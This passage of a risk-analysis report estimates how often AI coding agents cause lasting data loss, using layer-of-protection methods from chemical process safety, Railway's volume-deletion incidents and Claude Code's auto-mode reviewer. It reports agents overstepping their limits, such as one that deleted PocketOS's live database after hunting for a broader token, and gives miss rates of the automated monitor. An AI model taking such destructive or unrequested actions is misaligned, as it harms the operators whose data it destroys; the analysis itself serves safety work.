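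The paper also argues that past incidents are a biased guide to catastrophic attacks, because most attackers want money and have little reason to bring down the system they profit from. That argument doesn't apply to accidents, since an agent that deletes a database by mistake isn't choosing a profitable target. The main difficulty with accidents is that the largest losses are too rare to appear in most samples.

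### How agent use divides among segments

Using these weights requires knowing who runs agents, how much they run them and what they could lose. No public source appears to report what share of agent use comes from hobbyists, startups and enterprises.

Anthropic's study of expertise comes closest. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software and data jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance. But the same programmer might work for a bank, for a startup and on personal projects. In its earlier study, Anthropic suggested that users had moved from hobby projects to work tasks after the winter holidays, which would shift usage between segments even if the users stayed the same.

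The study left out non-interactive use, in which agents run without anyone exchanging messages with them. Anthropic says this makes up a substantial share of activity. Humans also seem least likely to approve each action in this kind of use, so leaving it out could bias estimates of exposure downwards.

Interactive use appears to be moving closer to live systems. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21% over the seven months. Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. This estimate doesn't include the value of the data the agent can reach. A one-line correction to a company's main database might cost $50 as freelance work but put millions of dollars at risk.

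Counts of products are a poor substitute for counts of users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) classes 13 of its 30 agents as enterprise platforms, but a product with ten customers counts as much as one with ten million. The index reports that 12 of the 30 agents either had no usage monitoring or only notified users who reached a limit, so some operators may have trouble measuring how much their own agents do.

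The British survey breaks down AI use by business size, but it counts each business once, and a large one may run far more agents than a small one.

Ranking segments by incident rate instead of incident count can reverse their order. Cyentia Institute found that businesses with under $100 million in revenue had the largest share of security incidents, but companies with over $100 billion had by far the most incidents per company. Public reporting probably exaggerates the second result, because a breach at a famous company is hard to conceal.

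If enterprises ran 1% of deployments in Example A instead of 10%, and hobbyists took over the other 9%, the true expected loss would fall by 30%, to about $2,000. The product of the averages would fall much further, from $119,000 to about $19,500. A tenfold error in the enterprise share would therefore change the true figure less than one careless enterprise deployment in a hundred, which raises it by 71%.

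## How does clustering change the estimated value of a safeguard?

A new safeguard prevents lasting harm only in deployments that already had all three conditions. Its value therefore depends on which deployments receive it, and an analyst can't work out that value from averages alone.

In Example B, 5% of deployments are careless and have each condition with probability 0.8, while the other 95% are careful and have each with probability 0.01. Suppose every deployment in one of these groups gains a working backup and nothing else changes.

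The average rate of missing backups starts at 0.0495, of which careless operators contribute 0.04 and careful ones 0.0095. If only careful operators gain backups, the average drops to 0.04, a fall of 0.0095 / 0.0495, or 19%. The other two averages stay the same, so an analyst who multiplies the three would expect 19% less harm. The true joint probability hardly moves:

> before: 0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.01³ = 0.02560095
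>
> after: 0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0 × 0.01² = 0.0256

Harm falls by about 0.004%.

If backups go only to careless operators, the average drops to 0.0095, and the analyst would expect 81% less harm. But the true joint probability drops by over 99.99%, to 0.95 × 0.01³, or 0.00000095.

The table applies this to 100,000 deployments, with the attempt rate and reconstruction odds used earlier.

| Who gains backups | Backups added | Expected fall in harm | True fall in harm | Cases of lasting harm afterwards |
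|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful operators | 950 | 19% | 0.004% | 64 a year |
| Careless operators | 4,000 | 81% | Over 99.99% | One in about 420 years |

Each backup added in the careless group prevents 6,400 times as much harm as one added in the careful group, because the other two conditions are both present in 64% of careless deployments but only 0.01% of careful ones.

Adding backups lowers the product of the averages by the share of deployments without backups that receive one, but it lowers harm by the share of deployments with all three conditions that receive one. These shares are equal if the new backups go to deployments at random. An analyst would then get the percentage reduction right but still badly underestimate the number of cases prevented, because the starting estimate was 211 times too low.

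Optional safeguards could easily miss the operators who need them. Suppose 90% of careful operators without a backup adopt an optional one, but only 10% of careless operators without one do. The average rate of missing backups falls by 25%, but harm falls by only 10%. If a platform instead turns backups on for everyone, and a fifth of the careless operators who had none turn them off again, the average rate falls by 84% and harm by 80%.

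Adoption by careful operators can still be valuable if they have a lot to lose. In Example A, giving every enterprise a backup would reduce the number of cases by 0.07% but cut the expected loss by 34%.

### Who adopts optional safeguards

Nobody appears to have measured whether careful operators of AI agents adopt safeguards first, though companies sometimes seem to expect them to. Railway's *Changelog #0273* (2026) presents a new option as being for "security-conscious teams". The option lets administrators require two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, for everyone in a workspace. News of an incident may also lead the most careful operators to add more protection. After the PocketOS deletion, the Railway customer sungkhum started a forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, in which one participant reported adding a backup on top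 of the standard ones.

The developer survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* is better evidence, but it gives only partial support. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in these ratings, and differences between kinds of work accounted for 2.1%, so permissiveness is partly a personal habit. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review, and this association was significant in 48 of 77 comparisons.

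However, none of 110 comparisons showed a link between how much autonomy developers allowed in a given kind of work and whether they used a given safeguard. Permissive developers did not compensate with more safeguards, but they did not clearly use fewer either. If that holds more widely, optional safeguards would reach careless operators more often than in the invented example above. The sample was again too small to rule out weak associations.

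Warnings alone may not make people review agents' actions much more closely. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other respondents. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. It may exist because people who approve actions freely run into more incidents, and probably not because knowing about incidents makes people careless.

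Requiring a safeguard in one place doesn't necessarily spread it to others. *DuoLungo* (2026) asked 57 people whose university required two-factor authentication whether this had motivated them to adopt it for other accounts, and 40 said no. But 38 of the 57 already used it elsewhere, so some may have said no because they needed no encouragement.

Even operators who make an effort may get less protection than they think. Claude Code users can write rules in an instruction file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads but which doesn't block anything. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 of these files and found that only 4% to 16% of the security rules retrieved from them matched a control built into Claude Code, depending on how strictly a match is defined. For example, a built-in control can block a particular publishing command, but none can recognise every customer secret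 in a log. Yan did not check whether the developers had turned on the matching controls.

More precise rules may not solve the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that participants wrote stopped fewer unwanted actions than either approving each action individually or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer.

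### Railway's changes

PocketOS and at least one other Railway customer lost live databases through the command that deletes volumes. Eleven days earlier than PocketOS's loss, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* having used the command to delete the wrong one of two volumes while repairing a database. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a 48-hour delay to its API that applies to all customers, even those who change no settings and don't know about the risk. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the delay on May 1, and Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also delays deleting the backups. Applying the delay to everyone matters because, by Abdelwahab's account, many new customers arrive through an AI agent and have a much wider range of experience than the engineers Railway originally built for.

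The 48-hour delay offers only narrow protection, though. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported losing all production data after replacing a volume on May 7. Someone replied that the delay would help if the customer had deleted the old volume, but that nothing could be done if they had wiped it. The delay also wouldn't help if an agent deleted tables inside a database but left the volume in place.

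Ordinary backups could help with deleted tables, but they are optional. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* explains how customers can turn on scheduled backups and point-in-time recovery, which restores a database to a chosen moment in roughly the past four weeks. According to the same guide, wiping a volume still deletes its backups, although a reply in the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* promised to separate the two.

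Even a safeguard that reaches everyone can work less well for careless operators. Railway lets users recover a deleted volume for two days and emails them a restoration link. That is enough time for a business with customers waiting at the counter, but the owner of a neglected side project might not notice in time, even with the email.

Railway has done less about broad credentials. Abdelwahab promised to re-examine how customers choose a token's level of access. dimau later asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, and the accepted answer was that Railway had none. It recommended telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, which protects only operators who follow the advice and whose agents obey.

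Other companies have made different choices about backups. Replit (2026) introduced daily backups of production databases in September, but operators must turn them on. The database company ScyllaDB now keeps backups for a day after a customer deletes a cluster of database servers, unless the customer opts out.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for people who had already stopped relying on human approval. Claude Code has long had a bypass mode, which turns off nearly all permission prompts. In auto mode, a second language model reviews potentially risky actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for.

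Many users who kept the prompts were not reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of prompts, and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip all prompts but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action.

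Careful reviewers seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own data. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that auto mode would still let 11% through.

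The study also suggests that human and automated review are not independent. Auto mode missed 116 commands and the testers missed 910. If these misses were independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands, but they missed 110. The testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it blocked. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise, so adding human review to auto mode would help less than their separate miss rates imply.

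Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may already have been more careful. The tester study avoids this problem because it tested both kinds of review on the same commands.

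Auto mode began as an optional preview for Team customers in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It became the default on most other plans in August, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions.

The default may still not reach the people Anthropic built it for. Shortly before the change, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. A session starts in that mode only if the user chose it at launch or in a saved setting, and either choice overrides the default. Anthropic asks some users with a saved setting whether they want to switch, but it doesn't report how many accept. Some people who use bypass mode aren't being careless, since they run Claude Code in isolated environments where it can do little damage.

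Example B shows how much clustering could change the estimated value of a safeguard. We assume that auto mode stops 89% of destructive actions, and we treat "auto-approval" in the example as bypass mode. The earlier calculations assumed that human reviewers stop every destructive action, so the table also includes the testers' rate of 13.6%.

| Approval settings | Cases of lasting harm a year |
|---|---|
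| Bypass mode or perfect human review | 64 |
| Bypass mode or human review that stops 13.6% | 78 |
| Auto mode replaces human review, but bypass users stay as they are | 66 |
| Auto mode replaces both | 9 |

If bypass users don't switch, the new default prevents about 12 cases a year when human review is as weak as in the study, and causes about two more when human review is perfect. If they do switch, it prevents most of the harm under either assumption about human review. The number of bypass users who switch therefore matters more than small improvements in auto mode's accuracy.

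Companies can solve this problem for their own staff with managed policies, which override employees' personal settings. Anthropic lets administrators disable bypass mode for a whole organisation, and Garner Health has made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. A policy like this could reach the one careless team in an otherwise strict enterprise, if the team uses a tool the company manages. But an administrator has to set the policy, and companies with attentive administrators may do so first.

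### What defaults cost

Claude Code asked for human approval by default, but by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without it. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Auto mode ignores these broad rules while it is on, but they take effect again when the user returns to manual approval.

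Some of these permissions may not reflect what users want. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn that repeated approvals may be a sign of fatigue, and advise toolmakers not to treat them as a lasting preference. In 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, users approved commands when the prompt didn't make clear how their files would be affected.

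A default that interrupts less may therefore protect more people than a stricter one that people turn off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. In Example B, a default that stops 89% of destructive actions and that every careless operator keeps on would prevent more harm than a perfect default that a fifth of careless operators turn off.

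People may also take more risks once they feel protected, which researchers call *risk compensation*. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed developers about what would make them give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers wanted limits on what agents can do, a clearer view of their actions, or a way to undo them. Better safeguards could therefore directly lead developers to supervise agents less closely.

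More agent activity alone is unlikely to cancel the benefit. Among Anthropic's business customers, auto mode users submit about 25% more code changes, though the people who adopted it may already have been more productive. If auto mode lets through 11% of destructive actions and human reviewers let through 86%, agents in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many destructive actions for the same number to get through.

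Careful operators who relax their other precautions could do more damage. In the table's best case, auto mode replaces both human review and bypass mode, and nine cases of lasting harm remain each year. If careful operators' rates of missing backups and broad credentials then rose from 1% to 20%, there would be about ten more cases a year. The total would still be far below 64, but careful operators would account for over half of it.

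## How does chemical process safety treat conditions that may be linked?

Chemical engineers have argued for years about which probabilities belong in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Each probability below 1 lowers the estimated risk, so an analyst who needs a plant to meet a safety target has a reason to look for more of them. When engineers include such a probability, they say they are *taking credit* for it.

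### When an analyst may take credit

AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* requires an enabling condition to be independent of the rest of the event sequence. The analyst also needs data on how often the condition is present, and the company must be able to keep that figure valid over time. For the dangerous recipe that a plant runs one month a year, a probability of one twelfth is valid only if its pumps are no more likely to fail in that month than in any other, and only until the production schedule changes. If the data are poor or the figure can't be kept current, the analyst should leave the condition out, which is equivalent to using a probability of 1.

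Conditional modifiers can also be linked to each other. *Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* describes the usual three (ignition, occupancy and injury) as independent factors. But AIChE warns that analysts can't estimate the chance of death separately from the chance that someone is present, because both depend on how large an area they treat as affected. A wider area is more likely to have someone in it, but a person near its edge is less likely to die.

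### Peak risk

An annual average can hide a short period of high risk. AIChE defines *peak risk* as the level of risk from an activity while it is going on. *The Application of Peak Risk Concepts within a Corporate Risk Program* (2009) gives the example of a job that lasts one week a year. An analyst who multiplies that week's risk by 1/50 to get an annual average could approve the job even if the risk during the week were 50 times what the company normally accepts. A plant that made a different product every week, and approved each one this way, could run at 50 times the accepted level all year.

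The annual figure for each product would be correct, but comparing it with a limit meant for a whole year's operation is a mistake. Leaving out the time factor would solve this but could direct a lot of safety spending to one-off jobs, so the 2009 paper proposes a second limit for peak risk.

Annual averages cause a further error when several conditions peak together. Suppose an operator moves a database once a year and, for that week only, gives an AI agent administrator rights, turns off approval and suspends backups. Each condition is present for 1/52 of the year, and multiplying the three fractions gives 1/140,608. But the three conditions always occur together, so the correct figure is 1/52, which is 2,704 times as large. The error would be just as large if every operator did this, so conditions can cluster in time even when no operator is more careless than another.

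Chemical plants face the same danger when safety systems are out of service. *Safety System Impairments and the Need to Manage Peak Risk* (2012) attributes the 1984 gas leak disaster in Bhopal, India, partly to impaired safety systems that turned an unlikely accident into a near certainty. It recommends tracking annual and peak risk separately and adding temporary precautions while a system is impaired.

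### Why two originators of LOPA distrust these factors

William Bridges and Art Dowell helped invent LOPA and were principal authors on the 2001 book about it. Both advised against a book on enabling conditions and conditional modifiers when the Center for Chemical Process Safety considered one around 2010. Many members of the steering committee already used these factors and wanted the book. Bridges joined the project and mainly contributed warnings.

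Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events*, still recommend generally avoiding these factors, mainly because companies can't check them as they check equipment. An engineer can test whether a relief valve opens but has no similar way to test whether an area will be empty when a vessel bursts. They also have not yet found an operating company that properly tracks changes that could make such a figure wrong.

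Bridges and colleagues consider the probability that someone is present the most misused factor. Suppose workers spend a tenth of their time near a reactor. If a corroded pipe breaks without warning, there is roughly a 10% chance that someone is there. But if rising pressure first sets off an alarm, people go to find out what is wrong, and the chance is close to 100%. In one incident, a problem arose at shift change, and the people troubleshooting it included operators, mechanics, engineers and foremen from both shifts. Bridges and colleagues would allow a figure of 10% only for sudden, unannounced releases in places where people spend less than an hour a day.

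A second example is a chemical reaction that takes eight hours and can run out of control if cooling is lost during a critical two-hour phase. Suppose the plant makes 100 batches a year and its cooling fails once every ten years. The critical phases take up 200 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 2.3%. Multiplying that fraction by the failure rate gives one runaway reaction about every 440 years. But a cooling failure that starts outside the critical phase may go unnoticed until that phase begins. If operators never notice in time, every failure causes a runaway reaction, so the plant has one every ten years.

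The failure is no more likely to start during the critical phase than at any other time, but multiplication gives the wrong answer because the failure persists until that phase begins. To prevent this error, an AIChE rule allows credit for time at risk only if the plant reliably detects and corrects hidden failures before the critical phase. Cooling-water alarms can meet this requirement if operators are not allowed to start the critical phase while an alarm is active. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that some plants also run a dummy batch to test the equipment before a hazardous reaction.

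The same paper describes a water pipe in Houston with an electric heater to stop it from freezing. The heater loses power once a year, and freezing weather lasts about one week in 52. If the two are independent, the pipe freezes about 0.02 times a year. If cold weather causes the power cuts, the pipe freezes once a year. Even if cold weather caused only one power cut in ten and the rest occurred at random, the pipe would freeze about 0.12 times a year, six times the independent estimate.

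Bridges and colleagues reviewed about 200 LOPA scenarios for one large client to see how common such mistakes are. The client had misused both the probability of someone being present and the probability of a vessel rupturing about 90% of the time. It had misused time at risk in essentially every case where it appeared.

These rates come from the authors' consulting work and may not be typical. The authors and the client's analysts judged each use against the authors' recommended practices, some of which are stricter than AIChE's. The client also relied on these factors to meet very demanding targets, so it had an unusually strong reason to apply them too liberally. The paper doesn't report how often each factor appeared or how much correcting the errors changed the risk estimates.

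### The cost of assuming the worst

Leaving these factors out can also lead to bad decisions. AIChE notes that assuming every flammable release will ignite can significantly overstate the risk and hides which releases are likely to ignite. If a company's targets call for best estimates, an overly cautious analysis can misdirect its safety spending, and each additional factor set to 1 can make this worse.

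In *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (2020), process safety consultant Stephen Beedle considers a vessel in a remote part of a plant that could burst if it overfilled. People are rarely nearby and there are few sources of ignition, so setting the probabilities of someone being present and of ignition to 1 could inflate the risk of a death by a factor of 10 to 100. The same plant might have a fired heater with a control panel beside it. During start-up, a worker always stands there and introduces a flame, so both probabilities really are 1. Because the cautious method inflates only the vessel's risk, the company might spend its money there first when moving the heater's control panel would save more lives.

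Beedle's analysis of the vessel shows how to handle a link without dropping the factor. He uses a 0.1 probability that someone is present if a faulty level control causes the overfilling, but 1 if an operator's mistake during start-up causes it, because the operator is there. Using 0.1 for both would have lowered the total by only 15%, since start-up mistakes contribute a small part of this vessel's risk. The error would be much larger for a vessel that overfilled mainly during start-up.

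The two sides agree on more than their recommendations suggest. Beedle also warns against relying on conditional modifiers, and would re-examine any analysis in which they provide more than 20% to 30% of the required risk reduction. In their paper on 30 years of LOPA, Bridges and colleagues say the industry has tended to overestimate risk and buy unnecessary safety systems. They would avoid this by building the chances of ignition, of someone being present and of death into the severity categories, and by accepting a higher calculated frequency for each accident. If a company sets these factors to 1 but keeps a target designed for best estimates, its analysis will be more cautious than the target assumes.

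### Fuel tanks after Buncefield

In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England and the vapour exploded. The fire spread to 20 large tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, but Bridges and colleagues point out that the explosion happened early on a Sunday morning and could have killed many people on a normal working day.

Fuel companies later sent LOPA studies of their tanks to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), by HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory, covers a sample of 15 studies, seven of them in detail. In several, the analysts had split the starting event into steps and multiplied their probabilities without considering whether the steps were independent.

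One company estimated how often a ship would deliver too much ethanol. It multiplied 14 deliveries a year by a 0.001 chance that the ship carried more than its documents stated, a 0.001 chance that an outside inspector would miss this, and a 0.1 chance that the tank operator would fail to notice. The result was one such event in about 700,000 years. If the inspector tended to trust the documents, the first error would make the second far more likely. If it made the second certain, the estimate would be one event in about 700 years. Chambers and colleagues concluded that the company's frequencies were too low.

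Some studies used one fact to justify several factors. For example, low staffing was counted twice, once as a reason why nobody would be in the danger area and again as a reason why nobody would die. Many studies also didn't show that their protection layers were independent. Two layers often seemed to share a level gauge or a controller, and operators who handled routine tasks often had to respond to alarms too. The laboratory reviewed only the companies' documents and didn't count how many studies had each problem, so its review supports the warnings of Bridges and colleagues but not their 90% figure.

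Similar mistakes appeared in a later round of studies. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes a site where two operators checked the level of fuel in a tank. The analyst gave each a 0.001 chance of error and multiplied the two figures to claim that both would be wrong once in a million checks. According to official guidance, a second check by a colleague may reduce the error rate only a little, or not at all.

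How separate two layers must be is disputed. Beedle argues that requiring complete independence is often too strict, because two control loops in the same computer system can be separate enough if they use different input and output cards. In his example, the combination of relaxing this rule and using conditional modifiers lowered the estimated risk by a factor of 40. But a claim of separation can be wrong. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes equipment whose overfill protection depended on its ordinary control system, so when the control system failed, the protection also failed and petrol escaped.

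Chambers and Pearson recommend treating conditional modifiers as a chain, in which each probability assumes that everything before it has happened:

> probability of a death = P(ignition) × P(someone present, given ignition) × P(death, given ignition and presence)

This formula is correct whether or not the factors are linked. It also makes the double counting of low staffing easier to spot, because the last factor already assumes that someone is there. However, the conditional probabilities may be harder to obtain than the averages.

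### Layers tested on the same day

Two protection layers can be linked even if they share no equipment, staff or cause of failure. Suppose a layer works when engineers test it, and the probability that it has failed *t* years later is *λt*, where *λ* is a small failure rate. If tests are *T* years apart, the layer's average failure probability is *λT*/2, the formula that Bridges and colleagues use.

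Now let engineers test two such layers on the same day. At time *t* the layers fail independently, so the probability that both have failed is *λt* × *λt*, or *λ*²*t*². The average of *t*² between 0 and *T* is *T*²/3. Therefore

> average probability that both have failed = *λ*²*T*²/3
>
> product of the two averages = *λ*²*T*²/4

The true figure is 4/3 of the product. The difference, *λ*²*T*²/12, is the covariance, which arises because both layers are least reliable just before the next test. For three layers, the average of *t*³ is *T*³/4, while the product of the averages contains *T*³/8, so the true figure for all three failing together is twice the product. For *n* layers the ratio is 2ⁿ/(*n* + 1). This ratio holds even if the layers have different failure rates, because the rates cancel.

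Changing the test dates can reverse the error. If engineers test the second of two layers halfway between tests of the first, each layer's average failure probability stays the same, but the average probability that both have failed drops to 5*λ*²*T*²/24. This is 5/6 of the product of the two averages, and 37.5% less than with tests on the same day.

These corrections are small given how rough LOPA's inputs are. But a technician who makes the same mistake on two sensors during one visit could link their failures much more strongly.

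### From plants to AI agents

Many of these warnings apply to agent deployments. At PocketOS, a credential error led the agent to search for another token, just as an alarm leads workers to approach a failing vessel. This made the agent more likely to have a powerful token when it attempted the deletion than at a random moment. An estimate of how likely agents are to have broad credentials should be based on what they can reach when something has gone wrong.

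A broken backup can go unnoticed, like a failed cooling system. If backups stop in March and nobody tries to restore one, they will still be missing when the agent makes a mistake in June. Having the agent do risky work for only a few hours a month gives little protection if the backups are missing the whole time. A practice restoration before that work begins can reveal the failure, as a dummy batch can for a cooling system.

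The timing of reviews could matter too. Suppose an operator checks backups, credentials and approval settings on the same day every year, and the chance of a problem with each grows steadily from zero until the next check. Averaged over the year, the chance of having all three problems at once would then be twice the product of their average probabilities. Spacing the checks evenly through the year would reduce that chance by two thirds without adding any checks.

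The main difference is that engineers assess one plant at a time. Chambers and colleagues stress that companies must justify a LOPA for the particular site, where somebody can inspect the equipment and ask who responds to alarms. An estimate for AI agents often covers thousands of deployments that nobody has inspected. Even if no deployment has a shared component or a common cause of failure, the conditions may then be linked because the same operators tend to have all of them, as in Example B. A search for shared equipment would not reveal such a link.

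The closest parallel in the LOPA literature is a warning from Bridges and colleagues that a plant's failure rates are likely to drift in the same direction, because they all depend on the same management systems for maintaining equipment and preventing human error. An analyst at a poorly managed plant can assume higher failure rates for that plant. A population estimate mixes well-managed and poorly managed deployments, and raising every average by the same amount would not show which deployments have all three conditions.

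Entering a probability of 1 for every uncertain condition is also less suitable for a population, because it treats careful and careless operators as equally exposed. But a population can make it easier to measure how often conditions occur together. Protection layers at a single plant rarely fail together, so engineers have little data on it. A company with records of thousands of agent deployments could count those that have all three conditions.

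## How can the joint probability be estimated from incomplete data?

The right method depends on how much the analyst knows. The table lists seven methods, starting with those that need the least data. *X*, *Y* and *Z* again stand for a missing backup, broad credentials and auto-approval, and *x*, *y* and *z* are their marginal probabilities.

| Method | Formula for the joint probability | Data needed | Main weakness |
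|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | At least *x* + *y* + *z* − 2 (or zero), at most the smallest of the three | The marginals | The range is often wide |
| Unknown conditions set to 1 | For example, *x* × *y* × 1 | The marginals that are known | Can still be too low |
| Assumed ratio | *r* × *xyz* | The marginals and a guess at *r* | Ratios rarely carry over between populations |
| Segments | Sum of each segment's share × its own *xyz* | Marginals and share for each segment | Misses clustering within segments |
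| Conditional chain | P(*X*) × P(*Y* given *X*) × P(*Z* given *X* and *Y*) | Rates within smaller and smaller groups | Often rests on expert guesses |
| Latent class model | Sum of each hidden group's share × its own *xyz* | Joint data, preferably on four or more conditions | Assumes independence within each hidden group |
| Cross-tabulation | Deployments with all three / deployments examined | All three conditions for each deployment | Hardly any such data are public |

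### An estimate from published rates

Each marginal probability can be roughly estimated from published figures. DSIT found that 12% of British businesses had no backup and 27% did not restrict admin rights. For auto-approval, the estimate is 30%, the midpoint of Anthropic's range of roughly 20% to 40% of Claude Code sessions.

These figures come from different populations, since two describe British businesses and the third describes sessions with one coding tool. Admin rights are only a proxy for agent credentials. The calculation below shows how the methods work, but its result is not a reliable estimate of the share of deployments at risk.

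If the conditions were independent, the joint probability would be

> 0.12 × 0.27 × 0.30 = 0.0097

or about 1%. It cannot exceed 12%, the smallest of the three rates, and it could be zero. With the attempt rate and reconstruction odds used earlier, 100,000 deployments would suffer 24 cases of lasting harm a year under independence and 300 at the upper bound.

A bigger survey that measured the same three rates more precisely would hardly narrow this range, because it would not measure how often the conditions occur together. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *AGENT-RISK* for companies' logs of their agents' actions. Suppose a company wants to know how much harm it would prevent by stopping an agent whenever a monitoring model gives an action a high risk score. If the log records that harm occurred but not when, the company can't tell whether the stop would have come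 in time, and more logs of the same kind would not help. In one of the paper's tests, leaving out the timing raised the highest harm rate consistent with the data by up to 2.5 times.

Data on pairs of conditions narrow the range. Suppose 8% of deployments have a missing backup and broad credentials, and 8% have a missing backup and auto-approval. Only 12% have a missing backup, so these two groups must overlap by at least 8 + 8 − 12 = 4% of deployments. The joint probability of all three conditions then lies between 4% and 8%.

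### Filling the gaps with assumptions

An analyst who has no figure for auto-approval can set its probability to 1, as process engineers do with conditions they can't verify. The estimate becomes 0.12 × 0.27, or 3.2%, which is still too low if missing backups and broad credentials cluster strongly. In Example B, setting one condition to 1 and multiplying the other two gives 0.0495², or about 0.25%, when the true figure is 2.56%. The estimate is certain not to be too low only if the analyst sets every condition but one to 1. If the remaining condition is the rarest, the estimate equals the 12% ceiling.

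For human approval, though, a failure probability near 1 may be realistic. In Anthropic's study, paid testers let through 86% of dangerous commands. If 30% of deployments have no human approval and reviewers in the other 70% do no better than the testers, the approval layer fails with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.86, or about 0.90.

The next method multiplies the estimate that assumes independence by an assumed observed-to-expected ratio. DSIT's data gave a ratio of 2.6 for five basic security controls, which would raise the estimate to 2.5%. This figure is an illustration, because the ratio describes organisations that have five controls, not deployments that lack three. An analyst should try several ratios, including one below 1 in case operators substitute one safeguard for another, and report how the estimate changes.

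Ratios are hard to apply from one set of conditions to another because each set has its own maximum ratio. DSIT's survey also implied that businesses that had taken none of ten security steps were about 60 times as common as independence predicts. Applying that ratio here would give a joint probability of 58%, but it can't exceed 12%, the share of businesses that lack a backup.

An alternative is to measure how far the actual share lies along the range from the independent estimate to the ceiling. For DSIT's five controls, independence predicts 9%, the ceiling is 34% and the actual share is 24%, which is about 60% of the way to the ceiling. Moving the same fraction of the way from 1% to 12% gives 7.6%. There is no strong reason to prefer this method to the simple ratio, so the same finding about British businesses can produce estimates that differ by a factor of three.

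| Assumption | Share with all three conditions | Cases of lasting harm a year per 100,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Independence | 1.0% | 24 |
| Ratio of 2.6 | 2.5% | 63 |
| Auto-approval set to 1, other two independent | 3.2% | 81 |
| 60% of the way to the ceiling | 7.6% | 189 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 12% | 300 |

The marginals are also uncertain. The independent estimate is 0.65% if the auto-approval rate is 20%, and 1.3% if it is 40%. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had by June 2026 at some point used bypass mode or told the tool to stop asking about a shell command, and using that figure gives 2.0%. Auto mode, which has since become the default for many users, also lets the agent act without asking a human, so counting it might put the current rate higher still. The ceiling remains 12% in all these cases.

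### Segments and conditional chains

Estimating each segment separately and adding the results accounts only for clustering between segments. In DSIT's survey, separating large businesses from the rest leaves the estimated joint probability of lacking backups and not restricting admin rights at 3.2%. Large businesses make up 1% of the total, and 10% of them lack backups and 4% do not restrict admin rights.

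Dividing the population into segments hardly narrows the bounds either. In Example A, the upper bound on the joint probability is 43% for the whole population. Calculating separate upper bounds for hobbyists, startups and enterprises, then averaging them by each group's share, lowers it only to 39.5%. Dividing deployments by how they were set up might work better than dividing them by company size, since a vendor's quick-start instructions or a company-wide policy can determine several conditions at once.

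A chain of conditional probabilities captures all the clustering, as long as each rate comes from the group left by the previous steps. Suppose researchers inspect 1,000 deployments and find 120 without a usable backup. They then check the credentials of only those 120, and find that 48 are too broad. Finally they check the approval settings of those 48, and 25 use auto-approval. The joint probability is

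> 0.12 × (48 / 120) × (25 / 48) = 0.025

This takes 1,168 checks instead of 3,000. But the researchers never learn how common broad credentials and auto-approval are among the other deployments, so they can't calculate the observed-to-expected ratio.

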